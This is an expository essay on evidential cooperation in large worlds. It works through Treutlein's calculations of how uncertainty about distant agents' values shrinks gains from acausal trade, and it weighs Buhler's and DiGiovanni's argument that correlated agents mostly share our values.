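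Your gain therefore depends on how common your partners think you are, as well as on how common you think they are. Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, points out this problem in *Acausal trade*, a series of posts from 2017. An agent may work out who her best partners would be and still gain little from them if they have concluded from their own existence that agents like her are rare.

### The double decrease

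Treutlein's main example of how uncertainty shrinks the gains keeps the square-root returns and makes everything else symmetrical. The two types have equal resources, and each player assigns probability *p* to any other player being of its own type and 1 − *p* to that player being of the other type.

Suppose that every player spends a share *s* of its resources on its own values and 1 − *s* on the other type's. You can then expect *p* × √*s* from players of your own type and (1 − *p*) × √(1 − *s*) from the rest. Because the two types are in the same position, the bargaining solution gives them equal payoffs and makes those payoffs as large as possible. The best split has *s* and 1 − *s* in the ratio *p*² to (1 − *p*)², which gives each type √(1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)). Without a compromise, each would get *p*. The proportional gain is therefore

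√(1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)) / *p* − 1

| Belief in own type | Resources spent on the other type | Gain from the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 75% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The gain falls this fast because you are less likely to have a partner and each partner does less for you. When the belief in one's own type rises from 75% to 90%, the chance that another player is of the other type falls by a factor of 2.5, from 25% to 10%. Players of the other type also reduce what they spend on you from 10% to 1.2% of their resources, so the value each produces for you falls by a factor of nearly 3. Together, these changes reduce the help you can expect from them about sevenfold. When 1 − *p* is small, the gain is roughly (1 − *p*)²/2, so halving the chance of a partner leaves about a quarter of the gain.

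The term "double decrease" is Armstrong's. In the simplest setup of *Acausal trade*, agents sit in separate rooms, each may or may not exist, and each can act only in its own room. To see the effect there, suppose that helping another agent takes almost no sacrifice at first but more as you continue, so that after *x* units of help, you give up *x* for the next one. If your partner certainly exists, each of you should help until you would give up as much for another unit as your partner would gain from it, which happens at 1 unit. You each give up 0.5 in total and receive 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If each of you gives the other only a 50% chance of existing, you should both stop at 0.5 units. You then give up 0.125 and can expect to receive 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so your expected net gain is 0.125, a quarter of what it was.

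The same arithmetic shows that the expected number of partners is a poor guide to the gain. If helping one agent makes it neither easier nor harder to help another, ten partners who certainly exist are worth 5 units to you. A hundred possible partners, each with a 10% chance of existing, are worth only 0.5 units, even though the expected number is also ten. The gain is smaller because everyone in the second case spreads small amounts of help over many value systems, most of which no existing agent holds. Armstrong similarly concludes that popularity attracts trade more than proportionally when there is a double decrease.

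With square-root returns, trade never stops completely as long as the other type might exist. Treutlein explains this with what the economist Robin Hanson calls marginal charity. When a player spends everything on her own values, the last bit does her almost no good. If she moves 1% of her resources to the other type, she loses 0.5% of the value she was producing for herself, and the other type gets 10% of what her entire budget could have produced for it. That trade is worth making even if the other type is unlikely to exist. But at 90% confidence in her own type, very little more is worth trading after the first 1%.

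Oesterheld estimates that ECL is worth as much as having 1.5 to 5 times the resources. In this example, the compromise is worth as much to a type as multiplying its members' resources by 1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)², where *p* is the belief in one's own type. (This conversion is not in Treutlein's paper.) The multiplier is 2 when both types are equally likely, 1.11 when *p* is 75%, and 1.01 when *p* is 90%. It reaches the lower end of Oesterheld's range only when *p* is at most about 59%.

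### How fast returns diminish

Treutlein repeats the calculation with logarithmic returns, which also diminish, instead of square-root returns. Each doubling of the resources spent on a type then adds the same amount of value, so going from one unit to two adds as much value as going from one million to two million.

If each player has *r* units of resources, the best split gives *pr* to its own type and (1 − *p*)*r* to the other. The proportional gain is

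[*p* log(*pr*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)*r*)] / (*p* log *r*) − 1

which gives the following figures next to those for the square root:

| Belief in own type | Square root | Logarithm, *r* = 100 | Logarithm, *r* = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 75% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

The formula holds only while (1 − *p*)*r* is above 1. (The paper's text mistakenly has *p* instead of 1 − *p* in this condition.) One unit of resources has a value of log 1, which is zero, so spending less than that on the other type would achieve nothing. Trade therefore ends when the other type's probability falls to one in a hundred if there are 100 units, or to one in a billion if there are a billion units.

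Players cut back much less on what they produce for the other type when returns are logarithmic. A player who assigns 90% probability to her own type divides her resources 9 to 1, in proportion to her beliefs. With square-root returns, she would divide them in proportion to the squares of her beliefs, 81 to 1. A small share is also worth more with logarithmic returns. As players' belief in their own type rises from 50% to 90%, a partner with a billion units reduces your share from a half to a tenth, but the value of what she produces for you falls by only 8%, compared with 84% under square-root returns. So with logarithmic returns, you lose mainly because partners are less likely, and very little because they are more cautious. Measured in units of utility instead of percentages, the gain from compromise falls by a factor of about 5.5 over this range, while the chance of a partner falls by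 a factor of 5. With square-root returns, the gain falls by a factor of 37.

The columns should be compared with care, because a percentage gain in utility depends on which outcome we assign zero utility. Treutlein assigns it to having one unit of resources for the logarithm and to having none for the square root. Converting the gains into extra resources avoids this problem, and the gap is still large. At 90% belief in one's own type, the compromise raises utility as much as multiplying one's resources by 1.01 under the square root, by about 1.2 under the logarithm with 100 units, and by about 7 under the logarithm with a billion units.

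#### Paretotopia

Treutlein connects the logarithmic case to "Paretotopia", a term from the technologist Eric Drexler's talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). An outcome is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Drexler uses "Paretotopia" for a range of futures in which every party is far better off than today. He thinks AI could make such futures possible by greatly expanding what we can produce.

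Drexler starts with two parties who split one unit of resources equally. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15 units, down from 0.5. But if the total grows a thousandfold, even a party that gets only 10% has 100 units, or 200 times what it started with. Taking 90% would multiply the other party's holdings by 1,800, compared with 1,000 under an even split, but on a logarithmic scale that gain is less than 10% larger. Drexler concludes that trying to grab everything isn't worth the risk of a conflict.

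Distant agents can't fight each other, so this last step doesn't apply to ECL. But getting some share still matters far more than getting a large one. Doubts about your existence reduce the share that others give you, but with logarithmic returns and plenty of resources, a smaller share is almost as good.

How much uncertainty shrinks the gains from trade therefore depends heavily on which kind of returns real value systems have. Returns to personal wealth are commonly assumed to be logarithmic, but this may not hold over such enormous ranges. Drexler's later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 a year to spend. She would probably care much more about going up to $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although the two gains are equal on a logarithmic scale. This suggests that returns to personal consumption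 eventually diminish even faster than logarithmic returns do, which would make trade even more robust to uncertainty.

Altruistic values may not have diminishing returns. If you want as many happy lives as possible, twice the resources might well produce twice the value. Two agents like this who disagree about which lives are worth creating are in the position of Oesterheld's paperclip queen and staple king, and they gain nothing by dividing up each region between them. ECL is mainly a proposal for altruists, so it seems risky to rely on the logarithmic figures without a specific reason to think that the altruists in question have logarithmic values.

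#### Trade without diminishing returns

Agents whose returns don't diminish can still gain if there is something they all value. *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, by the research group Forethought, gives an example in which each of a million people owns a distant galaxy. Each can use theirs to run simulations of themselves or to create something everyone values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Returns are linear for both. Each person does better for themselves by running the simulations, but everyone is better off if they all switch to creating what everyone values. Forethought takes this as a reason to encourage ECL, among other kinds of coordination.

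Treutlein's example with the shared act has the same structure. The shared act produces 2 units for everyone, and the selfish act produces 3 for one type. With many players, the gain from sharing is 33% if you give your own type a probability of 50%, 11% if you give it 60%, and zero if you give it two thirds or more. Beyond that point there is no small trade left, as there was with the square root, because neither type can offer a first bit of help at little loss to itself.

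The cut-off depends on how good the shared act is. If it produced 2.7 units for everyone, which is 90% of what the selfish act produces for one type, sharing would be better for anyone whose belief in her own type was below 90%. Someone with a belief of 75% would gain 20%, nearly four times as much as in the square-root example. Looking for acts that are almost as good as the best option under most value systems may therefore protect the trade better than learning more about how common each value system is.

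### More than two value systems

Treutlein's examples all have two types, but real cooperators presumably have many more value systems. The symmetrical examples are easy to extend to more types, and the figures in the next three paragraphs come from such extensions, not from his paper. With square-root returns, the proportional gain becomes the square root of the sum of the squared beliefs, divided by the belief in one's own type, minus 1.

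Suppose that you give your own type 50% and divide the other 50% equally between ten other types, instead of giving it all to one. If players of every type do the same, each of the other ten types gives yours only 5%. With square-root returns, the gain falls from 41% to about 5%. With logarithmic returns and a billion units, it falls only from 93% to 82%. Under square-root returns, then, most of the gain can disappear without any change in how common you think your own values are.

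A realistic variety of values need not ruin the trade, because variety also makes it less likely that your own type is anywhere near as common as 50%. In the earlier example with ten value systems, someone who had observed only her own values gave her system 2/11 and each of the others 1/11. With square-root returns, she gains 80%, which is worth as much as having 3.25 times the resources and is well within Oesterheld's range. If she had treated all ten systems as equally common, she would have gained 216%.

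So if you think your own values are somewhat more common than any other, the gains shrink considerably, but a lot of them remain. Under the square root, the trade becomes nearly worthless only if you think your values are many times more common than each of the others. In the table for two types, a ratio of 3 to 1 was enough to reduce the gain to 5.4%, because there was only one other value system to trade with.

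### What the model leaves out

The figures also depend on the two sides being symmetrical, with the same resources, the same kind of returns and matching beliefs. Treutlein suggests studying asymmetrical cases in future work. He also assumes that everyone starts from a common prior and knows that the others do too. This is less realistic for ECL, and he warns that relaxing the assumption could reduce the gains further or make the analysis break down.

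Additive separability rules out some familiar values. Armstrong mentions an agent who counts only unique flourishing humans, so identical copies add nothing. In a very large universe, others may already have produced most of what she wants, and how much another person adds would depend on everything else that exists. He also thinks uncertainty about the number of agents matters differently for such values than for additive ones. Someone who wants more of a thing should be indifferent between one agent certainly producing it and a hundred agents each having a 1% chance of producing it, but an agent whose returns diminish across the whole universe may not be.

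Treutlein's model has a finite number of players, although a universe big enough for ECL is most likely infinite. He doesn't expect this alone to change his conclusions. He is more worried that value systems may vary continuously instead of falling into separate types. Grouping similar systems together could give something like his model, but he thinks the general case might have problems of its own.

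Nobody seems to have published a fuller version of the calculation since. CLR's list of work on ECL includes several pieces from 2023 by Lukas Finnveden, of which *Asymmetric ECL* is probably the closest in subject. Mathematicians have also continued to study dependency equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) examines a concept between these and Nash equilibria, in which a graph specifies which players' choices depend on one another. This might suit ECL, where some agents' decisions are presumably linked much more closely than others', but the paper does not calculate any gains from trade.

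## The case that we correlate mainly with agents who share our values

In Treutlein's model, the gains from trade depend on how likely you think it is that another player shares your values. To estimate this, you would need to know how common your values are among the agents whose decisions are correlated with yours, rather than among everyone in the universe, because uncorrelated agents will do the same thing whatever you choose. DiGiovanni suspects that your values are much more common among correlated agents than elsewhere, and Buhler gives an argument for a similar view.

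### Counting only the correlated agents

Suppose that 900 of 1,800 agents share your values and the other 900 share a different value system. If 1 in 10 of the agents with your values is correlated with you, but only 1 in 90 of the others, then you are correlated with 90 agents who share your values and 10 who don't. For the purposes of trade, your belief in your own type should therefore be 90% rather than 50%. Treutlein's formulas still apply, because the probabilities in them already reflect who reasons alike.

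Using the wrong figure can make a loss look like a gain. In the earlier example, a selfish act produces 3 units for one type and a shared act produces 2 units for both. Someone who used the 50% figure would expect to gain 33% from sharing. But 90% of the agents who respond to her choice have her values. She gets an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units per responding agent if they all act selfishly and 2 units if they all share, so sharing leaves her 26% worse off. Her own sacrifice is a tiny part of this loss, and most of it comes from other agents with her values, who do less for those values when they share.

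We therefore need to estimate how many times more likely an agent is to be correlated with you if it shares your values than if it doesn't. In this example, that ratio is 9. If there is only one other value system and it is equally common, a ratio of 9 makes the trade almost worthless under square-root returns. If there are many other value systems, the trade can still be worthwhile at a higher ratio.

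The table below extends the square-root example to several equally common value systems. It shows how many times the resources of the correlated agents who share your values would have to grow to benefit you as much as the compromise does. If there are *K* value systems and the ratio is *R*, the answer is 1 + (*K* − 1)/*R*². (This formula does not come from Treutlein's paper.)

| Ratio | 2 value systems | 10 value systems | 100 value systems |
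|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2 | 12 |
| 9 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

The largest figures are unrealistic because square-root returns make the first small contribution to each value system extremely productive. The more informative pattern is that tripling the ratio offsets the benefit of having nine times as many value systems. At a ratio of 9, it takes 42 equally common value systems to reach 1.5, the bottom of Oesterheld's range, and at a ratio of 30 it takes 451.

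So the sceptics don't have to show that we correlate *only* with agents who share our values. A ratio of 10 or 20 would be enough, unless the correlated agents' values are very diverse.

### Why similar reasoners might have similar values

DiGiovanni doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans and early AIs, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He wrote up the argument before CLR listed it in December 2025. When he linked to it on LessWrong, he said it basically holds up but is less important than other things people there could be thinking about.

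If he is right about superintelligences, leaving the trade to our successors won't help much. They might know far more than we do about what distant agents want but still find that hardly any agents with different values are correlated with them.

Buhler describes one way reasoning and values could become linked. He says he states his views in his June 2023 piece more strongly than he holds them, and he thinks a piece by DiGiovanni makes the same case better. He fully accepts that people should engage in ECL in theory, but doubts that it should change what anyone does.

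His example is Alice, a young woman who wants to spend her career preventing suffering on an astronomical scale. She hears about ECL and wonders if she should change her plans. Buhler thinks she should do so only if all of the following are true:

- A significant number of the agents correlated with her have different values.
- She can find out what those values are and how common each is among the correlated agents, or at least enough to find some useful rules of thumb.
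- She knows of something she could do that would serve the resulting compromise better than her original plan.

He concentrates on whether she can find out the values, and argues that she can't.

The argument starts from Buhler's view that two agents' decisions are correlated only if both accept a suitable decision theory, process evidence in similar ways, and have come across similar evidence. If their evidence or their ways of processing it differ, they will form different beliefs about whether their decisions are linked, and act differently. Buhler thinks Oesterheld often writes as if accepting a suitable decision theory were enough.

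Humans do not easily meet these conditions. Alice might react differently to the same argument depending on her mood, or trust it more when she hears it from a friend. Buhler suspects that even two versions of Alice on different days might not be correlated if they learned the same fact in different ways.

Buhler then asks us to imagine that Alice, just after lunch, plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against two opponents. One is Alice before lunch, and the other is a superrational agent picked at random from the multiverse who shares no origin with her. Most of us would bet that she is correlated with her earlier self and not with the stranger. He compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor. Unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features, but this is much rarer.

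Genes and experiences also shape what people value. So if two agents are correlated because they have similar genes and experiences, they probably have similar values. The values of the agents correlated with Alice would then be a poor guide to the values of superrational agents in general, and vice versa.

If correlation comes from similar origins, we have a reason to think that our own values are common among the agents whose decisions correlate with ours. This would undermine Oesterheld's main reply to the objection from ignorance, which is that we know no more about how common our own values are than about how common other people's are.

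Buhler considers two ways to rescue the trade. First, Alice could set aside the correlated agents who share her values and assume that the rest are typical of superrational agents. He replies that the rest also became correlated with her by some narrow route, and it would be surprising if agents were equally likely to take it whatever their values. She would also need to know how many of them there are compared with those who share her values, and he knows of no way to estimate this. Second, she could try to trace each route by which an agent might come to reason as she does, and predict the values it would lead to. He thinks this would take enormously detailed simulations, using up resources she could have spent on her original goal.

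He concludes that the agents correlated with Alice either roughly share her values or have values she can hardly predict. In both cases, she should carry on as before. If she tries to help the others anyway, he expects her to give something up and get nothing back, because there are many more ways to help the wrong values than the right ones. He thinks everyone should start from this assumption, and that anyone who wants us to act on ECL must provide evidence against it.

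### What the argument from origins leaves open

The lunch example compares two individuals, but Alice trades with a population. Suppose that one superrational agent in a trillion is a near-copy of Alice, and that half of these near-copies are correlated with her, compared with only one in a billion of the other agents. Then, on average, every trillion superrational agents include half a near-copy and about 1,000 other agents who are correlated with her. These other agents outnumber the correlated near-copies by 2,000 to 1, even though any given near-copy is 500 million times more likely to be correlated with her than any given agent who isn't one.

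These numbers are made up, and Buhler could reply that correlated strangers are far rarer than one in a billion. But the lunch example doesn't show that they are. We would have to know how quickly correlation weakens, and how quickly the number of agents grows, as agents become less like Alice.

The biological comparison has a similar problem. Animals on Earth that look alike are usually related because all known animals here are related. Agents in regions that have never been in contact can't inherit anything from each other, so they can only have *similar* genes and experiences, produced by similar conditions. (The many-worlds interpretation is an exception, since two branches can share a past.) The argument therefore depends on whether the conditions that produce similar reasoning also produce similar values. That seems plausible for people who grew up reading the same books, but it is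 less obvious for two species that each had to learn to plan, cooperate and do mathematics.

The fragility of correlation supports the sceptical conclusion only if it weakens correlations with agents who have other values more than correlations with agents who share ours. If Alice's mood can break the link between her and her earlier self, it weakens her correlation with agents who share her values as well as with those who don't. If both fall by the same proportion, their ratio stays the same. As the earlier examples showed, a correlation that is equally weak for everyone makes no difference to whether an altruist should trade.

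Buhler also assumes, for simplicity, that any two agents are either correlated or not, but Oesterheld's case relies on huge numbers of agents who are each slightly correlated with us. If we count a one-in-a-thousand effect as no correlation, we exclude most of the trading partners he has in mind.

Buhler concedes that the gains could still be fairly large if the number of correlated agents is enormous or infinite, even if only a tiny fraction have different values. This seems too generous to ECL. In a larger universe, Alice can expect more help from agents with other values, but she also has more to lose from agents who share hers. In Treutlein's model, once there are many players, only the proportions of players with each set of values matter.

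### Which decisions have to match

Agents who want different things will usually do different things. Any correlation between their decisions has to be in a more general choice, such as whether to follow ECL.

The argument about exact copies also covers deterministic reasoners who follow the same procedure in highly similar situations, according to a post on the blog of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), as CLR was then called. The reasoners' values can still differ if the procedure treats values as an input. For example, two drivers can use the same route planner to reach different cities. If one of them finds out that the planner avoids toll roads, she also learns something about the other's route.

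*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* applies this idea to a single abstract choice, whether to commit to doing your best from now on for the combined values of the agents you cooperate with. The paper expresses optimism that many different agents would find this commitment natural, that agents can make such commitments, and that they are all in reasonably similar situations when they decide. If so, it doesn't matter that one agent could later build a society of artists while another could only relieve suffering.

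Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* makes a similar case for following a general cooperative policy. An agent following this policy departs from its own values only when it can expect to benefit by those values. The argument for following the policy doesn't refer to anyone's particular situation. Finnveden therefore finds it plausible that different agents' choices to follow it are closely analogous, which would make those choices strongly correlated.

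The commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* who doubted that trying now is enough agrees that much depends on this claim, and is surprised that supporters of ECL don't emphasise it more. The commenter thinks it favours ECL but is unconvinced, partly because of the same doubt. You could try to make your future self more willing to help by changing your values now, for instance by spending time with people who care about different things. The commenter would be wary of doing anything irreversible because of such a complicated argument.

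Abstract choices should be easier to match than concrete ones because they depend on fewer details, but they still depend on some. Buhler writes that if he felt ambitious, he would approach a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by assuming that he and the other player are not correlated, looking for reasons to change his mind, and then working out whether to cooperate. On a lazier day, he would start with the same assumption, decide that looking for reasons wasn't worth the time, and defect. These two versions of him have the same values and decision theory, but they differ on the most abstract question, whether to think about the matter at all.

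This example counts against a tight link between correlation and values. Buhler on an ambitious day may have more in common with an ambitious stranger than with himself on a lazy day. If correlation depends mostly on patience, or on how someone handles a strange argument, the correlated agents could have a wide range of values.

Thinking about ECL may weaken some correlations. In a comment on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, another reader imagines an agent who is just like you except that it isn't reasoning about ECL. Your reasoning might make the two of you choose differently, so you have to ask whether the correlation still holds once you take that reasoning into account. You then remain correlated mainly with agents who are asking the same question.

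However, a small group can still have varied values. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that agents may fall into clusters according to how they make decisions, and may be correlated only within their own cluster. It points out that the values in such a cluster could still be roughly representative of a much larger group, such as all civilisations that arose by evolution and their digital descendants. For example, if one agent in a million reasons as you do, and values don't affect which ones do, your cluster has the same mix of values as the whole population.

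The same piece adds that influence may run in only one direction. Suppose that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. The piece tentatively concludes that Alice should benefit Charlie, whose choice is evidence about hers. If Bob follows the same rule, he benefits Alice. So even an agent who knew exactly whose choices hers was evidence about might not know whose values to serve.

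### Independent in principle, but in fact?

Oesterheld's examples of the twenty sadists and of Yudkowsky and Tomasik show that agents with very different values can reason superrationally, but not how often this happens.

Two traits can be independent in principle and still be correlated in practice. Speaking Dutch doesn't make people tall, and a short person can learn it. But Dutch speakers are taller than average, because most of them come from the same part of the world. A good guess about the height of a randomly chosen Dutch speaker would therefore take their language into account.

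Values might also affect who accepts the argument for ECL. In Treutlein's example with a common and a rare type, the rare type gained proportionally more from the compromise, so people with unusual values may find the argument more attractive. This would link values to superrational reasoning without giving the correlated agents similar values, since people with unusual values often have little in common with one another. The gains from trade would shrink only if the people who accept the argument shared particular values.

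#### What surveys of Newcomb's problem can tell us

Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey of philosophers provides some evidence about how strong the link is on Earth. The correlations it found were weak, about 0.15 at most. To convert that figure into the ratio from the table, suppose that philosophers are evenly divided both on some question of value and on Newcomb's problem. With a correlation of 0.15, 57.5% of those on one side of the value question take the evidential side, compared with 42.5% of those on the other, which is a ratio of about 1.35. A ratio of 9 would require a correlation of 0.8.

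This is good evidence against a strong link between values and decision theory among philosophers. It doesn't refute Buhler, who thinks two agents must accept the same decision theory, process evidence alike and have seen similar evidence. The survey didn't measure the last two. If each of the three requirements independently favoured agents with your values by the same factor of 1.35, the combined ratio would be about 2.5, which would shrink the gains without eliminating them. A combined ratio of 9 would require each factor to be about 2.1.

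Another reason for caution comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, quoted in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, who distinguishes statistical correlations from the evidence that a choice gives to the person making it. Evidential decision theory uses only that evidence. Ahmed applies the distinction to a well-known example in which a hidden condition causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. A woman who already knows that she wants to smoke learns nothing more about her health by lighting a cigarette. Similarly, you know your values and your favourite decision theory before you choose whether to cooperate. A survey can measure how often such views occur together, but not what your choice would add to what you already know about distant agents.

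The LessWrong surveys suggest a stronger link. LessWrong members have unusual values, and 91% of those who took a side favored the non-causal choice, compared with about 40% of philosophers.

But the link could easily be an accident of history. LessWrong's members read many of the same essays, some on decision theory and some on ethics, and may have picked up their views on both together. Buhler has this kind of common origin in mind, and it gives a LessWrong member good reason to expect other members who accept superrationality to share her values. On a distant planet, the first people to take superrationality seriously may have learned about it from monks or insurance brokers, and picked up very different values from them. Her decisions may or may not correlate with theirs, depending on whether the way people come to an idea affects how they act on it.

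Superrational cooperators everywhere probably share some traits, such as caring about what happens far away, because Oesterheld's conditions for taking part require them. Cooperators are also willing to act on abstract arguments. Anyone with these traits should expect most of her trading partners to share them. This narrows the range of values but leaves plenty to trade, since the art lover and the suffering reducer both have all of these traits.

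### If all rational agents came to agree

Moral realists who expect all rational agents to arrive at the same values have a more general reason to doubt that there is much to trade. If they are right, ECL is unnecessary but harmless, because the compromise consists of the values everyone already has, and an agent who serves it gives nothing up. Under Buhler's view, by contrast, many agents with other values would welcome Alice's help, but she would lose by helping them because they would not respond in kind.

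If you are unsure about convergence and have to act before finding out, you could still lose some of the gain from compromise. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that all correlated agents share your values, and a 70% chance that they are evenly split between your values and another system. The probability that any given correlated agent shares your values is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. With square-root returns and a partner with matching beliefs, the gain from the compromise falls from 41% to about 14%.

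The plausibility of this depends on two easily confused claims: that there are moral truths any sufficiently rational agent could discover, and that every agent who discovered them would care about them. Oesterheld's sadists cast doubt on the second claim. They can understand an argument about cooperation without becoming kinder, so understanding an argument about morality might not make them kinder either.

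Partial convergence seems more likely than complete convergence. Rational agents might all conclude that pointless suffering is bad and still disagree about art, tradition, or how many people there should be. They could then trade over these other matters.

### Agents who do the opposite

The least helpful agents considered so far are those whose choices are uncorrelated with yours. It would be worse if agents with other values tended to do the opposite of what you do, because your cooperating would then be evidence that they will defect.

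There is a limit to how much negative correlation a large group can contain. Count each agent's decision as 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. The variance of such a decision is at most 1/4. The variance of the total number of cooperators is the sum of the *n* individual variances, plus the covariances for all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Since a variance can't be negative, the average covariance must be at least

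−1/(4(*n* − 1))

With two agents the limit is −1/4, which they reach only if they always do opposite things. With the twenty players of the donation game it is −1/76, and with a billion agents it is about −1/4,000,000,000. If every agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, then on average, one agent's cooperating rather than defecting can reduce the expected number of other cooperators by at most one. Positive correlations have no such limit, and can add millions of cooperators.

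But this only constrains the average. Suppose the agents form two equal blocs with different values. Agents in the same bloc always act alike, and the two blocs always act differently. The positive correlations within the blocs almost cancel the negative ones between them, and the average covariance is exactly at the limit. If you cooperate, everyone who shares your values gives something up, and nobody in the other bloc does anything for you.

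It is hard to see how blocs of agents who reason alike could make negatively correlated decisions. If both blocs were in the same position and understood it, each would conclude that it should serve itself, so they would act alike unless one responded to the argument differently. Strong opposition among all the blocs also becomes impossible as their number grows, because two blocs that both oppose a third will tend to agree with each other. With ten equal blocs that each act as one, the average correlation between blocs can't be lower than −1/9.

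### What the evidentialist's wager assumes about values

Under the wager that MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues defend, an altruist who is torn between the two decision theories should follow the evidential one, because correlated agents mean that more is at stake under that theory. This might also seem to give her a reason to take part in ECL.

Correlated agents' choices can raise the stakes for her only if those choices matter by her own values, which depends on what the agents value. The clearest case is when they share her values. Suppose a million correlated agents are all trying to save lives, and her making the evidentially better choice is evidence that each of them will save one more. She then has a million more lives to take into account.

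An altruist in this position has a strong reason to follow evidential decision theory and no reason to compromise with anyone. She could accept the wager in full and still agree with DiGiovanni about ECL. If the correlated agents have different values, their choices matter to her only so far as they affect something she cares about, either by coincidence or because they are trading with her. The wager can show that she should give correlated agents a great deal of weight in her decision, but she needs to know what they want before she can tell whether this gives her a reason to trade.

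## What distant agents probably value, and how anyone could know

Nobody has observed a civilisation other than ours, so any estimate of what distant agents value must rest on indirect evidence. Oesterheld describes two ways to get it. We can study the people around us and treat their values as a sample, or we can study the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution, and work out what they would produce on other planets.

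For the first approach, the best people to study would be those who reason superrationally, but there are too few of them for a useful survey. Humans in general are easy to survey but less relevant. Even a perfect survey of human superrationalists could mislead us, because most superrationalists elsewhere may be nothing like humans.

The second approach could in principle tell us everything we need to know, including about values that no human holds, but Oesterheld thinks it is probably very hard to predict how these processes turn out. He therefore suggests combining the two approaches by starting with something humans value and asking whether evolution systematically favours it. A value that evolution favours in this way is probably common in the universe, while one that humans came to hold by accident is probably rare.

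### Learning from a single civilisation

A made-up example shows how much we can learn from a single civilisation. Suppose there are 1,000 values that each turn up in 1% of civilisations, and 5 that each turn up in 90%. A civilisation then has, on average, 10 of the rare values and 4.5 of the common ones. If you pick one of your own civilisation's values at random, there is a 31% chance that it is a common one, compared with 0.5% if you pick from all 1,005 values. Finding a value in your own civilisation is therefore strong evidence that it is common elsewhere, but most of the values you find there are still rare.

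There is also a 41% chance that your civilisation lacks at least one of the five common values. You could not discover this by studying your own planet, however carefully.

Human values are still our best evidence about what distant agents value. Finnveden argues in *Implications of ECL* that if some people value a thing for the universe as a whole, this proves that evolved species sometimes come to value it. For values that no human holds, he can offer only basic guesses, such as that aliens would prefer more space to less and cooperative neighbours to hostile ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* similarly describes a minimal version of ECL in which we cooperate as fully as possible with the value systems we already know well.

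To go further, we need a theory that picks out the common values, but we risk telling just-so stories, which are plausible explanations, invented afterwards, of why a trait had to evolve. In the example, suppose we can convincingly explain 80% of the common values and 20% of the rare ones. If we keep only the values we can explain, 64% of them will be common. But if we can invent convincing explanations for 60% of the rare values, the figure falls to 38%, hardly better than the 31% we had without a theory.

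Researchers can test an evolutionary explanation of a human trait by deriving a new prediction from it and checking it, but nobody can do this for the morals of extraterrestrials. Oesterheld found little earlier work on the subject, and he doesn't expect academics to take up something so untestable. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Buhler doubts that we will ever find solid evidence about the values of the agents we are correlated with.

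Our own values can also distort our guesses. Oesterheld thinks it can be right to serve what agents would want if they were better informed, instead of what they say they want. If a thirsty woman asks for your glass of water, not knowing it is poisoned, you shouldn't give it to her. But we know the arguments for our own views better than those for other people's, so we can easily persuade ourselves that everyone would agree with us after enough reflection. Oesterheld imagines a mother who concludes that anyone who had spent as much time with her son would put him ahead of all other children.

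Oesterheld feels a similar temptation. He worries about the suffering of wild animals, and would like to think that environmentalists would come to see nature his way if they learned more about it. An environmentalist could just as well think that Oesterheld would change his mind if he spent more time looking at nature. He proposes idealising other agents' values only in ways those agents would accept, though he admits that finding out what they would accept is very difficult.

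### Why only far values count

Many people who want their country to legalise cannabis would still be uncomfortable if their daughter started smoking it regularly. Their support for legalisation is a far value, which is a value about distant places, times and strangers, while their discomfort about their daughter is a near value. ECL involves only far values, because whatever we do happens a very long way from the agents we are trying to benefit. Neither side needs to know how the other wants its friends to behave.

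Psychologists have hardly studied what people want for alien civilisations, so Oesterheld turns to construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to this theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, involve socially distant people, or are unlikely to happen. Abstract thinking is supposed to work in much the same way for all four kinds of distance. If it does, we can also learn something about what people would want for other planets from studies of how they think about strangers or the far future. In experiments that Trope and Liberman describe, people who were thinking abstractly paid more attention to the central features of a situation, and cared more about whether an outcome was desirable than about whether it was feasible.

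Oesterheld sees some good reasons to expect the same of other intelligent species. Every animal must deal with its immediate surroundings, but it needs to think about distant things only if it does things like plan ahead, make tools for later use or live in large groups. Species that build civilisations presumably do all of these. This makes it plausible that aliens think about distant things in a separate, more abstract way. It is weaker evidence of what they want when they think that way, and all the experiments were on humans.

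Some human values seem to weaken when people think abstractly. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph's moral foundations theory divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Oesterheld cites work by Jaime Napier and Jamie Luguri in which thinking abstractly reduced people's preference for the last three.

Those three would also be hard to serve from a distance. Oesterheld quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that American conservatives respect their own group's authorities, not authority in general, and would be glad to see Iranians protest against theirs. Aliens might be as loyal and reverent as we are, but towards rulers and gods that nobody here has heard of, so promoting loyalty to our own rulers does nothing for them. Care and fairness are easier to serve because they don't have to refer to anyone in particular, though agents can limit even these to their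 own species, as Oesterheld's Namuhs do.

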